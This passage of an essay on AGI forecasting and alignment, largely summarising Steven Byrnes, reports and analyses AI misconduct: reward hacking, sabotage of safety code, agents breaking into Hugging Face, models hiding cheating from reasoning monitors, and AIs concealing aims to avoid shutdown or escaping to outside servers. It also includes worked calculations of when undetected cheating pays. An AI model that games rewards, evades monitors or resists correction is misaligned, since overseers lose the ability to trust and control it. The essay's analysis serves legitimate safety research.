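If LLMs do fall short, some other method must be possible, because people can do what LLMs can't. Byrnes argues that this method is fairly simple and that its main part is the cortex's learning algorithm.

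Part of his case rests on the genome, which has to contain the instructions for the brain's learning algorithm. The genome has about three billion letters at two bits each, or about 750 megabytes for the entire body. But this is a loose limit, since even 1% of that could hold more than a hundred thousand lines of computer code.

A reader also pointed out to Byrnes that evolution may have packed those instructions very tightly, so the algorithm could contain more separate ideas than its length suggests. The cell and the womb might also help determine the algorithm. Byrnes replied that the genome specifies the cell and the womb too, and that he doesn't consider the genome's size his strongest argument.

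Byrnes thinks rocket engineering is a better example. People can learn it, although nobody did anything like it when the human brain evolved, so the brain's learning algorithm can't depend much on inborn knowledge of particular subjects. It has to rely on very general assumptions, such as that patterns tend to recur or that things often consist of smaller things. Byrnes doubts that a learning algorithm with so few assumptions could be enormously complicated.

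The structure of the cortex seems to support him. It has about 100 million repeating units, each with roughly six layers, so scientists who understood one unit well might have little left to learn about the rest. Evolution also had little time to add complicated new machinery after our ancestors separated from those of chimpanzees. But that argument also supports the other side. If human intelligence came largely from having more of something that apes already had, then giving LLMs more of what they already have might also make them much more intelligent.

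Byrnes adds that a learning algorithm is much easier to understand than what it learns. For example, one critic says in a comment on *Foom & Doom 1* that a 30-page guide could convey the simple core of modern LLMs. Yet nobody can explain what most of the weights in a trained model do.

But the critic mentions the 30 pages to make the opposite point. LLMs took many years of research to reach their present abilities even though their core is simple, and the brain looks much more complicated. The inborn part of the brain may add to the difficulty. The essay in Asterisk suggests that evolution gave the brain many highly specific cost functions (measures of error that learning tries to reduce), which train different parts of the cortex to learn what the animal needs. If the cortex depends on this guidance, an engineer who copied only its learning algorithm might get a system that learns much less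 than a person.

An even simpler objection is that people have looked for the algorithm for decades and haven't found it. Byrnes accepts this, and says that the dozens of theories about what the layers of the cortex do contradict each other and that the simulations built on them are toys. If one of the theories were correct and complete, someone could turn it into a program that did everything the cortex does. Companies would pay a great deal for such a program, so one might expect someone to have written it by now.

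Byrnes replies that people sometimes miss simple ideas for a long time. Travellers carried suitcases for decades before anyone sold many with wheels. Statisticians were confused about cause and effect until Judea Pearl and others worked out a clear framework. Nobody has proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers, despite the million-dollar prize and lasting fame on offer, but its proof might still turn out to be short. Byrnes concedes that such sudden breakthroughs are rare when a technology promises extreme profits.

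His examples show that decades of failure don't prove the algorithm is complicated, but they are less helpful for predicting when researchers will find it. Mathematicians have worked on the Riemann hypothesis since 1859, and if working out the cortex's algorithm is a similar problem, 25 more years may not be enough.

### Who is building alternatives to LLMs?

Two of the best-known critics of today's methods now run their own companies. LeCun left Meta and founded AMI Labs, and David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo and AlphaZero, left Google DeepMind to found Ineffable Intelligence. Investors have reportedly put about a billion dollars into each, which is a lot for a company without a product but far less than the leading LLM developers spend.

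LeCun described his design in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022). The system learns a world model from video and other observations. It predicts a summary of what will happen rather than every pixel, so it needn't guess how each leaf on a tree will move. An actor proposes actions, and the world model predicts their results. A fixed part of the program then scores those results for things like pain or hunger, and a learned critic estimates future scores.

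As described, LeCun's design is quite brain-like in Byrnes's sense, because it plans with a world model and a critic, and its fixed scoring resembles the inborn part of the brain. LeCun wants to use as little trial-and-error learning from reward as he can, but a brain-like AI's world model would also learn from prediction errors. However, AMI Labs has mostly emphasised the world model. A world model alone wouldn't pass Byrnes's test, because it predicts what will happen but has no goals.

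Silver wants to build a system that learns from its own experience through reinforcement learning, without human data. He and Sutton described the idea in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), an essay about agents that learn over long periods from the results of their actions and plan with a model of the world. Such an agent would have nearly everything Byrnes expects of a brain-like system. It would also be a natural successor to MuZero, which Silver helped create. It is uncertain whether the company will build exactly this.

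Neither company has publicly shown a system that rivals LLMs at general work. Their funding shows that serious researchers and investors think LLMs could be overtaken, but a working system would be stronger evidence.

### What probabilities and dates do people give?

Few people have estimated how likely each kind of AGI is to come first. The estimates below are for related questions and use different definitions of AGI.

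| Forecaster | Estimate | What the estimate covers |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano, 2016 | Over 10% | Prosaic AGI that can replicate human behaviour |
| Byrnes | Well over 50% | People eventually build AGI that is sufficiently brain-like |
| Byrnes, 2025 and 2026 | 5 to 25 years | Superintelligent brain-like AGI |
| Karpathy, 2025 | About a decade | AGI of any kind |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | August 2028 | "Weakly general" AI |
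| Metaculus, July 2026 | October 2032 | The "first general AI system" |
| Forecasting Research Institute's superforecasters, spring 2026 | 2047 (median) | AI better than top professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation |
| Forecasting Research Institute's experts, spring 2026 | 2050 (median) | The same |

Christiano's 10% figure is a minimum, and he gave it before the first GPT model existed. He wanted to show that prosaic AGI was likely enough to deserve alignment research, and a 10% chance was enough for that argument. Reading the figure as a forecast for today's LLMs would be a mistake.

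In *What's the problem & Why work on it now?*, the first post of his series, Byrnes discusses the odds that people will eventually build brain-like AGI, as opposed to some other kind of AGI or none. His figure and Christiano's don't necessarily conflict, since a system can be both prosaic and brain-like. Byrnes's critic in the comments doubts that brain-like AGI is the most likely outcome even if AGI turns out to be very different from LLMs. Other workable designs may resemble neither brains nor LLMs.

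In *New version of "Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety"*, Byrnes says that brain-like AGI might also take less than 5 years or more than 25. He won't rule out the early 2030s because research can move fast, as it did between early 2018, when LLMs didn't exist, and the release of GPT-4 five years later. But he doubts that anyone will build it in under five years, given where the research stands now.

The Metaculus dates come from a public forecasting site, where each question has its own list of requirements. For example, the "first general AI system" must be able to assemble a model car, so programming skill alone would not qualify. The Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel of experts and a group of superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions. Its two dates assume that AGI arrives before 2100. The institute also says that, judging by recent benchmark results, its typical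 expert is substantially underestimating progress. Both sets of forecasts predate METR's November results and its study of Anthropic, which Zvi says led many people to expect AGI sooner. None of these forecasters had to say what kind of system they were predicting.

On this evidence, prosaic AI is more likely to come first. LLMs already do useful research, and no brain-like system is close to doing that. If Byrnes is right that brain-like AGI is at least five years away, LLM developers will face no serious competition from it until about 2030. If METR's horizon kept doubling every four months until then, it would grow about a thousandfold, from one week of human work to roughly twenty years. That extrapolation is unreliable, particularly for work that no program can check, but LLMs could fall well short of it and still reach AGI first. Brain-like AI would come first mainly if LLMs kept failing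 at judgement and at long projects, however good they became at everything else.

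## How hard is it to align systems that learn mainly by imitating people?

Byrnes expects brain-like AGI to be ruthless, but he thinks much better of today's LLMs. In *Foom & Doom 2*, he agrees with most alignment researchers that Anthropic's Claude probably isn't secretly plotting while behaving well. He thinks this is because LLMs get nearly all their skills by imitating people, and pick up human habits and norms in the process. If he is right, prosaic AI should stay fairly easy to align as long as its behaviour comes mainly from imitation. But developers keep adding reinforcement learning, which may undo the good behaviour.

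### Why might imitation help?

A pretrained LLM continues a text roughly as its author would have. Suppose a shopkeeper asks how to sell more umbrellas. People might suggest a display by the door, but hardly anyone would suggest bribing the weather forecaster to predict rain. An LLM is therefore unlikely to suggest it either, even if nobody trained it to avoid bribery. A system that learned only from umbrella sales would not have this reason to avoid bribery.

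Imitation also gives us some reason to think an LLM's kindness is sincere. When one person helps another in a text, the help is rarely the first step of a betrayal, so a model that continues the text will usually go on being helpful. Byrnes accepts that a pretrained model also produces a lot of rude or incoherent text, and a little kindness that would turn into betrayal if the chance came. Suppose that 60% of its behaviour is sincerely kind, 39% is rude or incoherent and 1% is treacherous. RLHF removes the rude and incoherent part because human judges mark it down. The judges can't tell treacherous kindness from sincere kindness, so RLHF makes both more common by the same factor. The ratio between them stays at sixty to one, and the model ends up about 98% sincere and 2% treacherous. Byrnes thinks this favourable ratio comes only from human-written text.

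He has some reservations about his own argument. Much of the training text is fiction or raw data, not a record of how people behave. LLMs also don't always extend what they have learned in the way a person would. Microsoft's Bing chatbot made death threats, and users can still "jailbreak" models, getting around their training with odd prompts, such as requests written in verse, that would persuade few people.

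*From Model Training to Model Raising* (Aydin, Cyron and colleagues, 2025) starts from nearly the same premise but reaches a gloomier conclusion. They agree that a model picks up most of its skills and its first values in pretraining. But it learns them from everyone who contributed to the text, so it becomes a "mixture of personas" and can play any of them in the right context. They call later alignment training "lipstick on a pig" because users can easily get round it and developers can accidentally undo it with further training. They propose rewriting the training text as the experiences of one narrator with good values, who might begin, "Today I'm reading *Moby Dick*." They haven't tested this, but they are right that imitation gives a model the habits of swindlers as well as honest people. Which habits it acts on depends on what later training favours.

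### How much of an LLM's skill comes from imitation?

We can also count the steps in Byrnes's invented example of a difficult proof in bits, where one bit is a doubling of the chance of success:

bits added = log₂(chance after / chance before)

| Stage | Chance of a correct proof afterwards | Bits added | Share of all bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained network | 10⁻⁵⁰ | | |
| Pretraining | 0.1% | 156 | 95% |
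| RLHF | 1% | 3.3 | 2% |
| RLVR | 30% | 4.9 | 3% |

Since the numbers are invented, the gap between this 95% and Byrnes's 99% doesn't matter much compared with the choice of measure.

The result depends heavily on where the count begins. If it begins with a model that writes competent but aimless mathematics instead of gibberish, and that has a one in ten billion chance of finding the proof, pretraining's share falls to about 74%.

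Bits are also a poor measure of usefulness. A mathematician using the model after RLHF would have to check about 100 attempts on average to find one correct proof, compared with three or four after RLVR.

The count also leaves out motives, which are central to alignment. If cheating earned the reward, the 4.9 bits that RLVR adds to the proof would be enough to raise a model's rate of cheating from 1% to 30%. Even if pretraining supplied 95% of a model's skill, a few bits of later training could determine whether the model uses that skill honestly.

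### Does reinforcement learning add abilities or select among them?

Byrnes thinks of later training as favouring some pretrained patterns of behaviour over others, and not as building new ones. Researchers have tested something close to this by comparing models before and after RLVR. Their usual measure is pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. For a single problem that the model solves with probability p on each attempt,

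pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Pass@1 measures how reliable a model is, and pass@k with a large k measures what it can do at all. In Byrnes's example, the pretrained model has a 0.1% chance of writing the proof on each attempt, but about a 64% chance of succeeding at least once in 1,024 attempts.

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known comparison of models before and after reinforcement learning (RL). It tested open models, including three Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters (the weights that training adjusts). The RL-trained versions did better with one attempt per problem, but the original models caught up and overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts, in mathematics, programming and problems with pictures. On Minerva, a set of technical problems, the original 32-billion-parameter model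 was about 9% ahead at 128 attempts. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports the same pattern in a newer model, Qwen3-14B. RL raised the share of problems it solved in one attempt (pass@1) by 2.1 points, but lowered the share it solved at least once in 64 attempts (pass@64) from 66.7% to 63.3%.

Training can raise a model's average success rate while reducing the range of problems it can solve. Suppose a model solves one problem 10% of the time and another 2% of the time, and RL raises the first figure to 90% but lowers the second to zero. The average success rate rises from 6% to 45%. But with 256 attempts at each problem, the original model will almost certainly solve both, while the trained model will never solve the second.

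Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026) object in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* that many of the original models' successes after many attempts are lucky guesses. Answers in the AIME, an American mathematics competition, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a model may guess the right one if it tries often enough. Wen and colleagues used another LLM to check the reasoning and counted only sound solutions. By this measure, a 32-billion-parameter model trained with RL stayed well ahead of the original model on the 2024 and 2025 AIME at up to 1,024 attempts. It had no such lead on Minerva, perhaps because its RL training consisted of mathematics problems with whole-number answers.

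The objection is good, though an LLM can also misjudge a proof. Yue and colleagues had checked some reasoning by hand. Excluding one ambiguous case, the original model had solved six especially hard AIME problems, and at least one of its solutions was sound for five of them. Six problems are too few to settle the matter. Programming should be a cleaner test because a program is unlikely to pass all its tests by luck, but the two teams got different results there with different models. Some training methods may add more than others.

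Yang (2026), in *What Outcome RL Buys*, compared 20 released RL-trained models with the models they started from, on physics and mathematics. The gain tended to come from finishing in time when the original model often hit the token limit before answering, and from being right more often when it usually finished. Problems that the original model had finished and got wrong in all eight attempts contributed at most 2.1 points to the gain. The original might have solved some of these on a ninth attempt, so even this figure may overstate what RL added. But all the original models had already learned to write out long reasoning, partly by imitating stronger models, which may have left RL less to add.

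There is a simple reason why RLVR struggles to teach a model something entirely new. In a common method, the model attempts each problem several times, and the training program scores each attempt against the rest of the group:

advantage = (reward − group's average reward) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards + ε)

The tiny number ε prevents division by zero. Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely. If every attempt fails, all the rewards and advantages are zero, so the model learns nothing from the problem.

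Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, got round this by alternating imitation with RL. In each of three rounds, they chose 20 problems close to the limit of what each model could solve, trained it on a teacher's solutions and then applied RL. Pass@256 rose by an average of 9.8 points over the original models, whereas ordinary RLVR lowered it by 0.5. This fits Byrnes's picture well, because the models got past their old limits with the help of imitation.

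Other experiments fit it less well. In *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025), Zhang, Neubig and Yue pretrained small models from scratch on arithmetic problems with 2 to 10 operations, so they knew exactly what the models had seen. RL on problems with 11 to 14 operations then taught the models to solve problems they had failed to solve in 128 attempts. The gain disappeared when the RL problems were much easier or much harder. Zhang and colleagues think this explains much of the dispute, because pretraining already covers a lot of ordinary mathematics and programming, leaving RL little to add there.

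RL can also teach a model to combine skills. In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) used models that already knew various ways of transforming a string of characters. RL taught them to apply one transformation after another, including in combinations and longer chains that they had never practised. Imitation, in the form of next-token prediction on the same data, didn't teach them this. But in a similar experiment, *Select and Improve* (2026) found that RL helped only if the model had already seen some examples of combined problems. In *OMEGA* (2025), success on problems that required a new kind of strategy stayed near zero in most cases after RL.

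Most of these problems are short, while companies increasingly train agents on long tasks. *KARL* (2026) describes an agent that searches document collections step by step. After three rounds of RL, the agent scored better with two attempts at a question than the original model did with sixteen. Of the questions that the original model had failed sixteen times, a related agent got 37.2% right at least once. Some of that gain is probably luck, since the original model might also have got a few right in another sixteen attempts. The original model also often used up its 200 steps without answering, so part of the gain may be what Yang calls finishing. Even so, these results are some evidence that RL adds more on long tasks than on short ones.

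Byrnes's rule of thumb holds up fairly well for the models that researchers can study, most of which are small. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic don't release the pretrained versions of their best models, so outsiders can't repeat the comparison on the models that probably get the most RL. Whether RL teaches a model anything new also matters less for alignment than the dispute suggests, because a model that learns nothing new from RL can still become less honest if RL favours the less honest behaviours it was already capable of.

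### Does good behaviour survive more reinforcement learning?

Byrnes thinks that RLVR gradually weakens good behaviour. It rewards success by whatever means, so it favours cheating wherever cheating works better than honest effort. In his view, as developers use it to make models more competent, the ratio of treacherous to sincere behaviour rises. They can make that rise smaller for a given gain in competence by repairing training tasks that a model can pass by cheating, but he doesn't know whether they can eliminate it. In 2025 he based this view partly on theory and partly on reports from heavy users that the new reasoning models lied and cheated more than older ones.

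Anthropic published a more careful test later that year. Its researchers gave a pretrained model documents describing ways to cheat at programming tasks, then trained it with RL on tasks from Claude's own training that they knew were vulnerable to cheating. One such trick is to make the program quit early so that its tests appear to pass. The model learned to cheat, as expected. At about the same point, it began to misbehave in ways that nobody had rewarded, such as pretending to share its developers' aims. When the researchers asked it to work on code for a safety research project, it tried to sabotage the code 12% of the time. RLHF then made it behave well in conversations, but it still misbehaved in some agentic tasks.

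One surprising remedy was to tell the model during training that cheating was acceptable. It still cheated, but most of the other misbehaviour didn't appear. A likely explanation is that imitation can spread bad behaviour as well as good, because people who break rules in human writing often have other vices too. A model that learns to cheat against its instructions may therefore pick up those vices as well, while a model that cheats with permission isn't breaking a rule and has no such person to imitate.

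The experiment shows that RL can trigger this, but not how often it does in practice. The researchers had told the model about cheating beforehand and had picked tasks with known loopholes, without which cheating would have earned no reward.

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, during a cybersecurity test. METR investigated and reported that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test's scorer worked. The test set-up was clearly at fault, because OpenAI had tried to isolate the agents and failed. But better isolation would only have stopped the agents, without changing what they were trying to do. A human security tester would know not to break into a stranger's company to find out how someone will grade his work, so whatever norms the agents had learned from people didn't hold them back. Reinforcement learning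 is an obvious possible cause, since it trains models to get whatever the scorer rewards. To confirm this, someone would have to run the same test on the model as it was before reinforcement learning.

Two months later, according to the Wall Street Journal, OpenAI shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests, the model hadn't reliably stayed within the scope of what it was authorised to do. This failure is harder to attribute to a faulty test, because OpenAI took the results seriously enough to shelve the release. It is weak evidence about RL in particular, since it could have come from any stage of training.

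The 2026 system cards, which are developers' reports on new models, are more encouraging. In February, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6 rarely deceived users or helped them with misuse, and that it was about as well aligned as the model before it. In April, it called Claude Mythos Preview its best-aligned model so far on nearly every measure. It added that Mythos probably also posed the greatest alignment risk of any model it had released, because a more capable model can do more damage on the rare occasions when it misbehaves. These models were much better than earlier ones at programming, where developers can easily use RLVR. If each gain in competence worsened behaviour by a fixed amount, these models should have behaved worse than earlier ones, so Anthropic has probably found ways to reduce that effect.

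But the developer ran these tests on its own models, and a model may behave better when it recognises a test. During one OpenAI training run, a measure of how often the model did so, called evaluation awareness, rose from 2% to 20.6% as RL went on. The rise is fairly direct evidence about RL, because it compares the same model at different points in its training. It also partly reflects the tests, since a model can't easily recognise a test that looks just like ordinary work. A model that notices a test may act no differently. But if RL keeps making models better at spotting tests, a clean system card will be weaker evidence of good behaviour for a heavily trained model than it was for the chat models of 2022.

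## How hard is it to align systems that learn mainly from reward?

Reinforcement learning may be wearing away some of the good habits that LLMs picked up from human writing. A brain-like AI would never have had those habits. It could learn a lot about people by watching them, but Byrnes argues in *Foom & Doom 2* that knowing what people do is different from wanting to do it. Someone who sees Ahmed standing in a queue learns that it leads to ice cream and that nobody minds him being there, but she has no reason to join it unless she likes ice cream. Most people also have some desire to do as others do, which Byrnes thinks comes from the human reward function. An AI without a similar desire could learn the same facts about people and use them as it uses facts about machines.

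He therefore expects a brain-like AI to be kind only while kindness serves its other aims. Nobody can check this on a real brain-like AI, but researchers understand how reward shapes behaviour well enough to say where things could go wrong.

### How does reward turn into a plan?

Imagine an AI that keeps a company's accounts and earns reward when the books balance. After each step, it compares what happened with what its critic expected:

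δ = r + γ × V(s′) − V(s)

new V(s) = V(s) + α × δ

This is the temporal-difference update, the rule from the café example split into two lines. V(s) and V(s′) are the critic's estimates before and after the step, r is the reward, γ discounts later reward, and α is the learning rate. The error δ is positive when things went better than expected.

Suppose α is 0.5, γ is 0.9 and every estimate starts at zero. The AI searches the archive, finds a missing invoice and enters it. The books then balance, which earns a reward of 6, and the AI's estimate for finding an invoice rises to 0.5 × 6 = 3. The next time it finds an invoice in the archive, its estimate for searching the archive rises to 0.5 × 0.9 × 3 = 1.35, although searching has never earned reward directly. After many repetitions, the estimate for finding an invoice settles near 6 and the estimate for searching settles near 5.4.

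The AI can then compare plans before it acts. For a plan of n steps, a typical score is

score = r₁ + γr₂ + … + γⁿ⁻¹rₙ + γⁿV(sₙ)

where the world model predicts the rewards and the final situation, and the critic rates that situation. The real reward function plays no part until the AI has carried out the plan.

This allows two kinds of failure. The reward function may give high scores to something its designers didn't intend, which the AI then exploits (specification gaming). Or the critic may learn a poor approximation of a good reward function, so the AI pursues the wrong thing in a new situation (goal misgeneralization).

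### What if the reward function is wrong?

In 2016, OpenAI trained an agent to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game that awards points for hitting targets along the course. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle and hit the same three targets each time they reappeared. It crashed into other boats, caught fire and never finished the race, but its score was on average about 20% higher than that of human players.

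Researchers used to discuss such failures a lot. Byrnes complains that the subject became almost a joke after ChatGPT, because LLMs give sensible, ordinary answers when someone asks for help making paperclips. He thinks the old worry still applies to brain-like AI, because its reward function will be code, and the AI will learn from what that code computes, whatever the programmers meant.

Developers could use a network trained on human judgements as the reward function, as they do in RLHF, but Byrnes thinks this wouldn't work for a brain-like AI. He says RLHF works because it only nudges a model that is already competent. Without a penalty for drifting too far from the original model, an LLM ends up printing something useless but harmless, like "bean bean bean". A brain-like AI would get its competence from reinforcement learning, so he thinks a similar penalty would leave it unable to do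 much. Without one, a capable planner would find and exploit mistakes in the reward network. He assumes that no intermediate penalty would work, and nobody has been able to test that on the kind of system he has in mind.

When a reward function makes an agent behave in ways developers don't like, they can switch the agent off, change the reward and train again. In *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025), Byrnes argues that this approach will keep working, and stay profitable, until an AI can plan around it. An AI that expects its programmers to switch it off if they notice its aims has a reason to hide them. Early attempts at concealment would probably fail, but he fears that developers would train away the clumsy attempts and think they had solved the problem.

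### When do wrongly learned values matter?

Lauro Langosco and colleagues showed goal misgeneralization clearly in 2022. They trained agents on CoinRun, a game in which a character runs past obstacles and earns reward for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it, the agents often ran past it to the end. The agents made this mistake less often if even a small percentage of the training levels had the coin in a random place.

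Byrnes thinks researchers who work on LLMs worry about this failure in too many situations, because they are used to systems that stop learning before release. The CoinRun agents weren't learning during the test, but a brain-like AI would be, so it would lower its estimate each time it reached the end of a level without getting a reward. With α at 0.25, an estimate of 10 would fall to about 4.2 after three such visits.

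In his view, goal misgeneralization matters mainly in two cases. One is when the AI takes an action that nobody can undo, such as copying itself to outside servers or rewriting its own reward function. The reward function may give the action a terrible score, but only after it is too late to reverse it.

The other is an experience that the AI deliberately avoids. Many people refuse to try a highly addictive drug because they don't want to become addicted. The drug would feel good, so their reward function would rate it highly, but their value function rates it badly, so they never take it and the reward never changes their values. Some people who are already addicted to opioids change their own reward to fit their values by taking naltrexone, which blocks the drug's effects. This is sensible for a person, but an AI could protect its aims from its programmers in the same way.

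Byrnes is right that continual learning would correct many mistakes, but the correction has to come soon enough, and the reward has to measure the right thing. If the bookkeeping AI makes a bad payroll decision, it can learn from the mistake, but the staff still go unpaid that month. Reward is also less useful for correcting a plan whose results take years to appear.

### Would rewards teach an AI not to get caught?

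In *“Behaviorist” RL reward functions lead to scheming*, Byrnes (2025) calls a reward function "behaviorist" if it depends only on what is visible from outside, such as the AI's actions and their results. Nearly all reward functions in use today are behaviorist. Byrnes argues that such reward functions would teach a brain-like AI to hide its aims from its overseers and pursue them later.

If overseers punish every lie they notice, the AI could learn either that lying is bad or that getting caught lying is bad. The punishments fit both lessons equally well, but some lies will go unnoticed and earn reward, which fits only the second. Byrnes expects the AI to learn the second lesson in the long run. That lesson is more complicated, but reinforcement learning handles exceptions well. A system that learns to play Pac-Man, for example, can learn that ghosts are dangerous except when they turn blue.

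Suppose the bookkeeping AI earns 6 for honest work. If it alters a record to make the books balance, it earns 10 when nobody notices, because the work takes less time, and −20 when somebody does. If p is the chance of detection, the average reward for cheating is

(1 − p) × 10 + p × (−20) = 10 − 30p

This is more than 6 whenever p is below about 13%. If the company raises the penalty to −100, the average becomes 10 − 110p, and cheating still brings more reward when p is below about 4%.

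The example assumes that the AI cares only about average reward, has no prior dislike of cheating and has cheated often enough to learn the average. It also assumes that every attempt is equally likely to be detected. A simple learner might not meet these conditions. Suppose it has cheated many times without being caught and rates cheating at 10. With α at 0.25, being caught once lowers that rating to 2.5. If it always chooses the option it rates highest, it will now work honestly and never learn that the real risk was only 1%.

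A learner that can tell when someone is watching would cheat only where it is unlikely to be caught. Suppose auditors catch 39% of cheating in the half of the accounts they check closely, but only 1% in the other half. Cheating everywhere would then be caught 20% of the time and earn 4 on average, less than honest work. But cheating only in the second half would earn an average of 9.7 there, or 8.9 if the penalty were raised to −100. The harsher penalty teaches the AI to be more careful about where it cheats, but cheating remains profitable.

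Byrnes expects a brain-like AI to learn in this second way, because it would have a detailed model of what its overseers can see. He therefore doubts that developers could make an AI honest with honeypots, which are fake opportunities to misbehave. He compares the AI to a prisoner whom guards have caught and punished several times for trying to escape. The prisoner has learned which attempts fail, but he still wants to be free, so he will leave if a riot kills the guards and opens the gate. Byrnes still recommends honeypots for checking whether training has worked.

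But the prisoner wanted freedom before anyone punished him, whereas the AI would have to learn from reward to value undetected cheating. If overseers caught nearly all cheating from the start, it might never learn this. Byrnes replies that no overseer is perfect, particularly when it's unclear what counts as misconduct. The AI may earn a little extra reward for a slightly flattering report, then for a slightly misleading one.

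Experiments support part of this argument. In 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind trained a simulated robot hand to grasp objects, rewarding it based on people's judgements of short videos. The hand learned to place itself between the object and the camera, which made it look as if it was grasping the object. It had no concept of being judged, so a system can learn to fool its overseers without intending to.

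In 2025, Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI studied a reasoning model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks during reinforcement learning. A second model caught 95% of the cheating when given the first model's written reasoning, and 60% when given only its actions. The team then penalised the first model for reasoning that revealed an intention to cheat. After enough of this training, the model still cheated often, but its reasoning no longer mentioned it. This is close to what Byrnes predicts, although it happened in an LLM and on tasks where cheating was possible.

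Going from cheating at work to escaping from a laboratory is a much bigger step. Byrnes argues that a copy of the AI on the internet could gather money and computing power, which would help with almost any aim. A bookkeeping AI, for example, might use the money to bribe the auditors. He compares the change in ambition to a child who enjoys climbing trees and then wants to go to outer space. But the AI might learn something much narrower, such as that altering old invoices is worthwhile, and his analogy doesn't show which lesson it would learn.

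One commenter on the post reasonably objects that each reward depends on what the AI did within some limited period, so training should favour seeking power only if doing so raises reward within that period. Byrnes replies that planners can look much further ahead than their experience extends, and gives the example of his ten-year-old son, who has a thirty-year career plan. Another commenter expects the period to grow to a year or even ten years, because much valuable work takes that long.

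Google DeepMind has studied a method called MONA that uses the first commenter's point. It trains an AI on short-term rewards and an overseer's approval of each step, so the AI isn't rewarded for a plan that succeeds later in ways the overseer didn't understand. Byrnes mostly accepts that this reduces the danger but thinks it would make the AI much less capable. The disagreement, still unsettled, is about how much useful work needs long-term plans that people can't follow.

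The first commenter also argues that overseers needn't be perfect, as long as the AI can't exploit their mistakes systematically. Byrnes changed the post in response and now grants that AI assistants might stop an AI of similar ability from getting much worse. He still thinks the AI would want to escape if it were sure of success. The difference between wanting to escape and being able to matters for safety in practice, but an AI that wants to escape is safe only as long as the overseers keep up with it.

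A third suggestion is to make the reward function pessimistic about anything it can't judge confidently. For example, it could use

cautious score = estimated reward − 5 × (standard deviation of the estimate)

If a strange plan has an estimated reward of 10 with a standard deviation of 2, its cautious score is 0, while an ordinary plan with an estimate of 6 and a standard deviation of 0.5 scores 3.5. The commenter adds that the AI would then have a reason to investigate strange plans safely, since better evidence would reduce the uncertainty. Cautious scoring should help with plans that look unusual, but it wouldn't help much with forged accounts that look exactly like honest ones, because the reward function would give them a wrong estimate with little uncertainty.

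Byrnes himself hopes to use "non-behaviorist" rewards, which depend partly on what the AI is thinking, and he looks to human social instincts for a model. But a commenter objects that the AI could learn to fake its thoughts as well as its actions. Byrnes partly agrees, and he thinks curiosity, a familiar reward of this kind, makes alignment harder. The OpenAI experiment also gives reason for concern, although written reasoning may be much easier to disguise than the activity inside a network.

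### How can an AI's aims change after testing?

A brain-like AI that passed every test and really did have good aims would still keep learning once it was put to work. Byrnes writes that "it becomes a different AGI as you run it." He expects it to come up with new ideas, keep those that work and build on them, as scientists do, until it understands its work in terms that nobody had when it was tested.

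An AI's aims can change as it learns, even if nobody gives it new ones. In *Conclusion*, the last post of his series, Byrnes explains that an idea gains value when reward arrives while the AI is thinking about it. Developers might therefore use examples to teach an AI what "being helpful" means, then reward it when it has that idea in mind. But the idea is clear only in familiar cases. Whether it is helpful to talk a believer out of a false religion, for example, depends on which part of "helpful" matters most, and the examples may not settle that. As the AI learns more, it will meet many such cases and resolve them in its own way. Byrnes calls this one of the most important open problems and says he has no great ideas for solving it.

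Ali Minai, an engineering professor at the University of Cincinnati, reaches a similar conclusion in *Bounded Alignment* (2025) without relying on Byrnes's theory of the brain. He argues that a useful general AI needs autonomy, creativity and lifelong learning, and that these qualities also let it misbehave. Over a long life it might lose its "factory settings" for good behaviour, either gradually or by choice. He thinks developers should aim for behaviour that is almost always acceptable to almost everyone, as we do with people and trained animals. That standard may be reasonable for a robot waiter, but it's less reassuring for a system that could do enormous damage in a single lapse, and Minai thinks general AI could come to out-think people.

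Byrnes says that continual learning corrects an AI's wrong values and also that it changes good ones. These claims are in some tension, but both can be true, because reward would keep pulling the AI's values towards whatever the reward function measures. Those values could drift where the reward function measures nothing, and could get steadily worse where it measures the wrong thing.

A commenter on Byrnes's post *“Sharp Left Turn” Discourse* is more optimistic, arguing that if capabilities grow smoothly, developers can learn from each generation of models and add whatever was missing to the training of the next. The commenter admits that AI systems improving themselves without people could break this pattern. The argument fits today's LLMs, which all run on the same weights until the next release, better than it fits brain-like AI. Copies of a brain-like system could start out identical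 but learn different things in different workplaces, so developers would learn less about the others from testing one. They could test each copy regularly or return it to an earlier state, but resetting a copy would erase what it had learned since then, and that learning is the main reason for using such a system.

### What do the designers of reward-based AI propose?

Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, accept that their agents will need suitable rewards. They want to base these rewards on measurements of the world instead of human opinions about the agent's plans. A person who judges a cake recipe in advance may reject a good one, but someone who eats the cake can tell whether it tastes good. If a user wants to get fitter, the reward could depend on her heart rate, sleep and step count, and if she wants to learn Spanish, on her exam results.

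The reward function would be a neural network that chooses and combines these measurements to suit the user's goal. Her feedback would gradually adjust the network while the agent learned from the measurements, so a small amount of feedback could guide a large amount of learning. Silver and Sutton call this bi-level optimisation, because one learning process improves the reward function and another improves the agent.

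Silver and Sutton think learning from experience has advantages for safety. An agent could notice that it was upsetting people and change its behaviour, and people could correct a bad reward function before the agent did too much damage. Learning from the physical world also takes time, which might slow down AI that improves itself. But Silver and Sutton admit that people would have fewer chances to intervene when an agent works alone for long periods, and that an agent that doesn't think in human ways might be harder to understand. They also say there is "no guarantee of perfect alignment".

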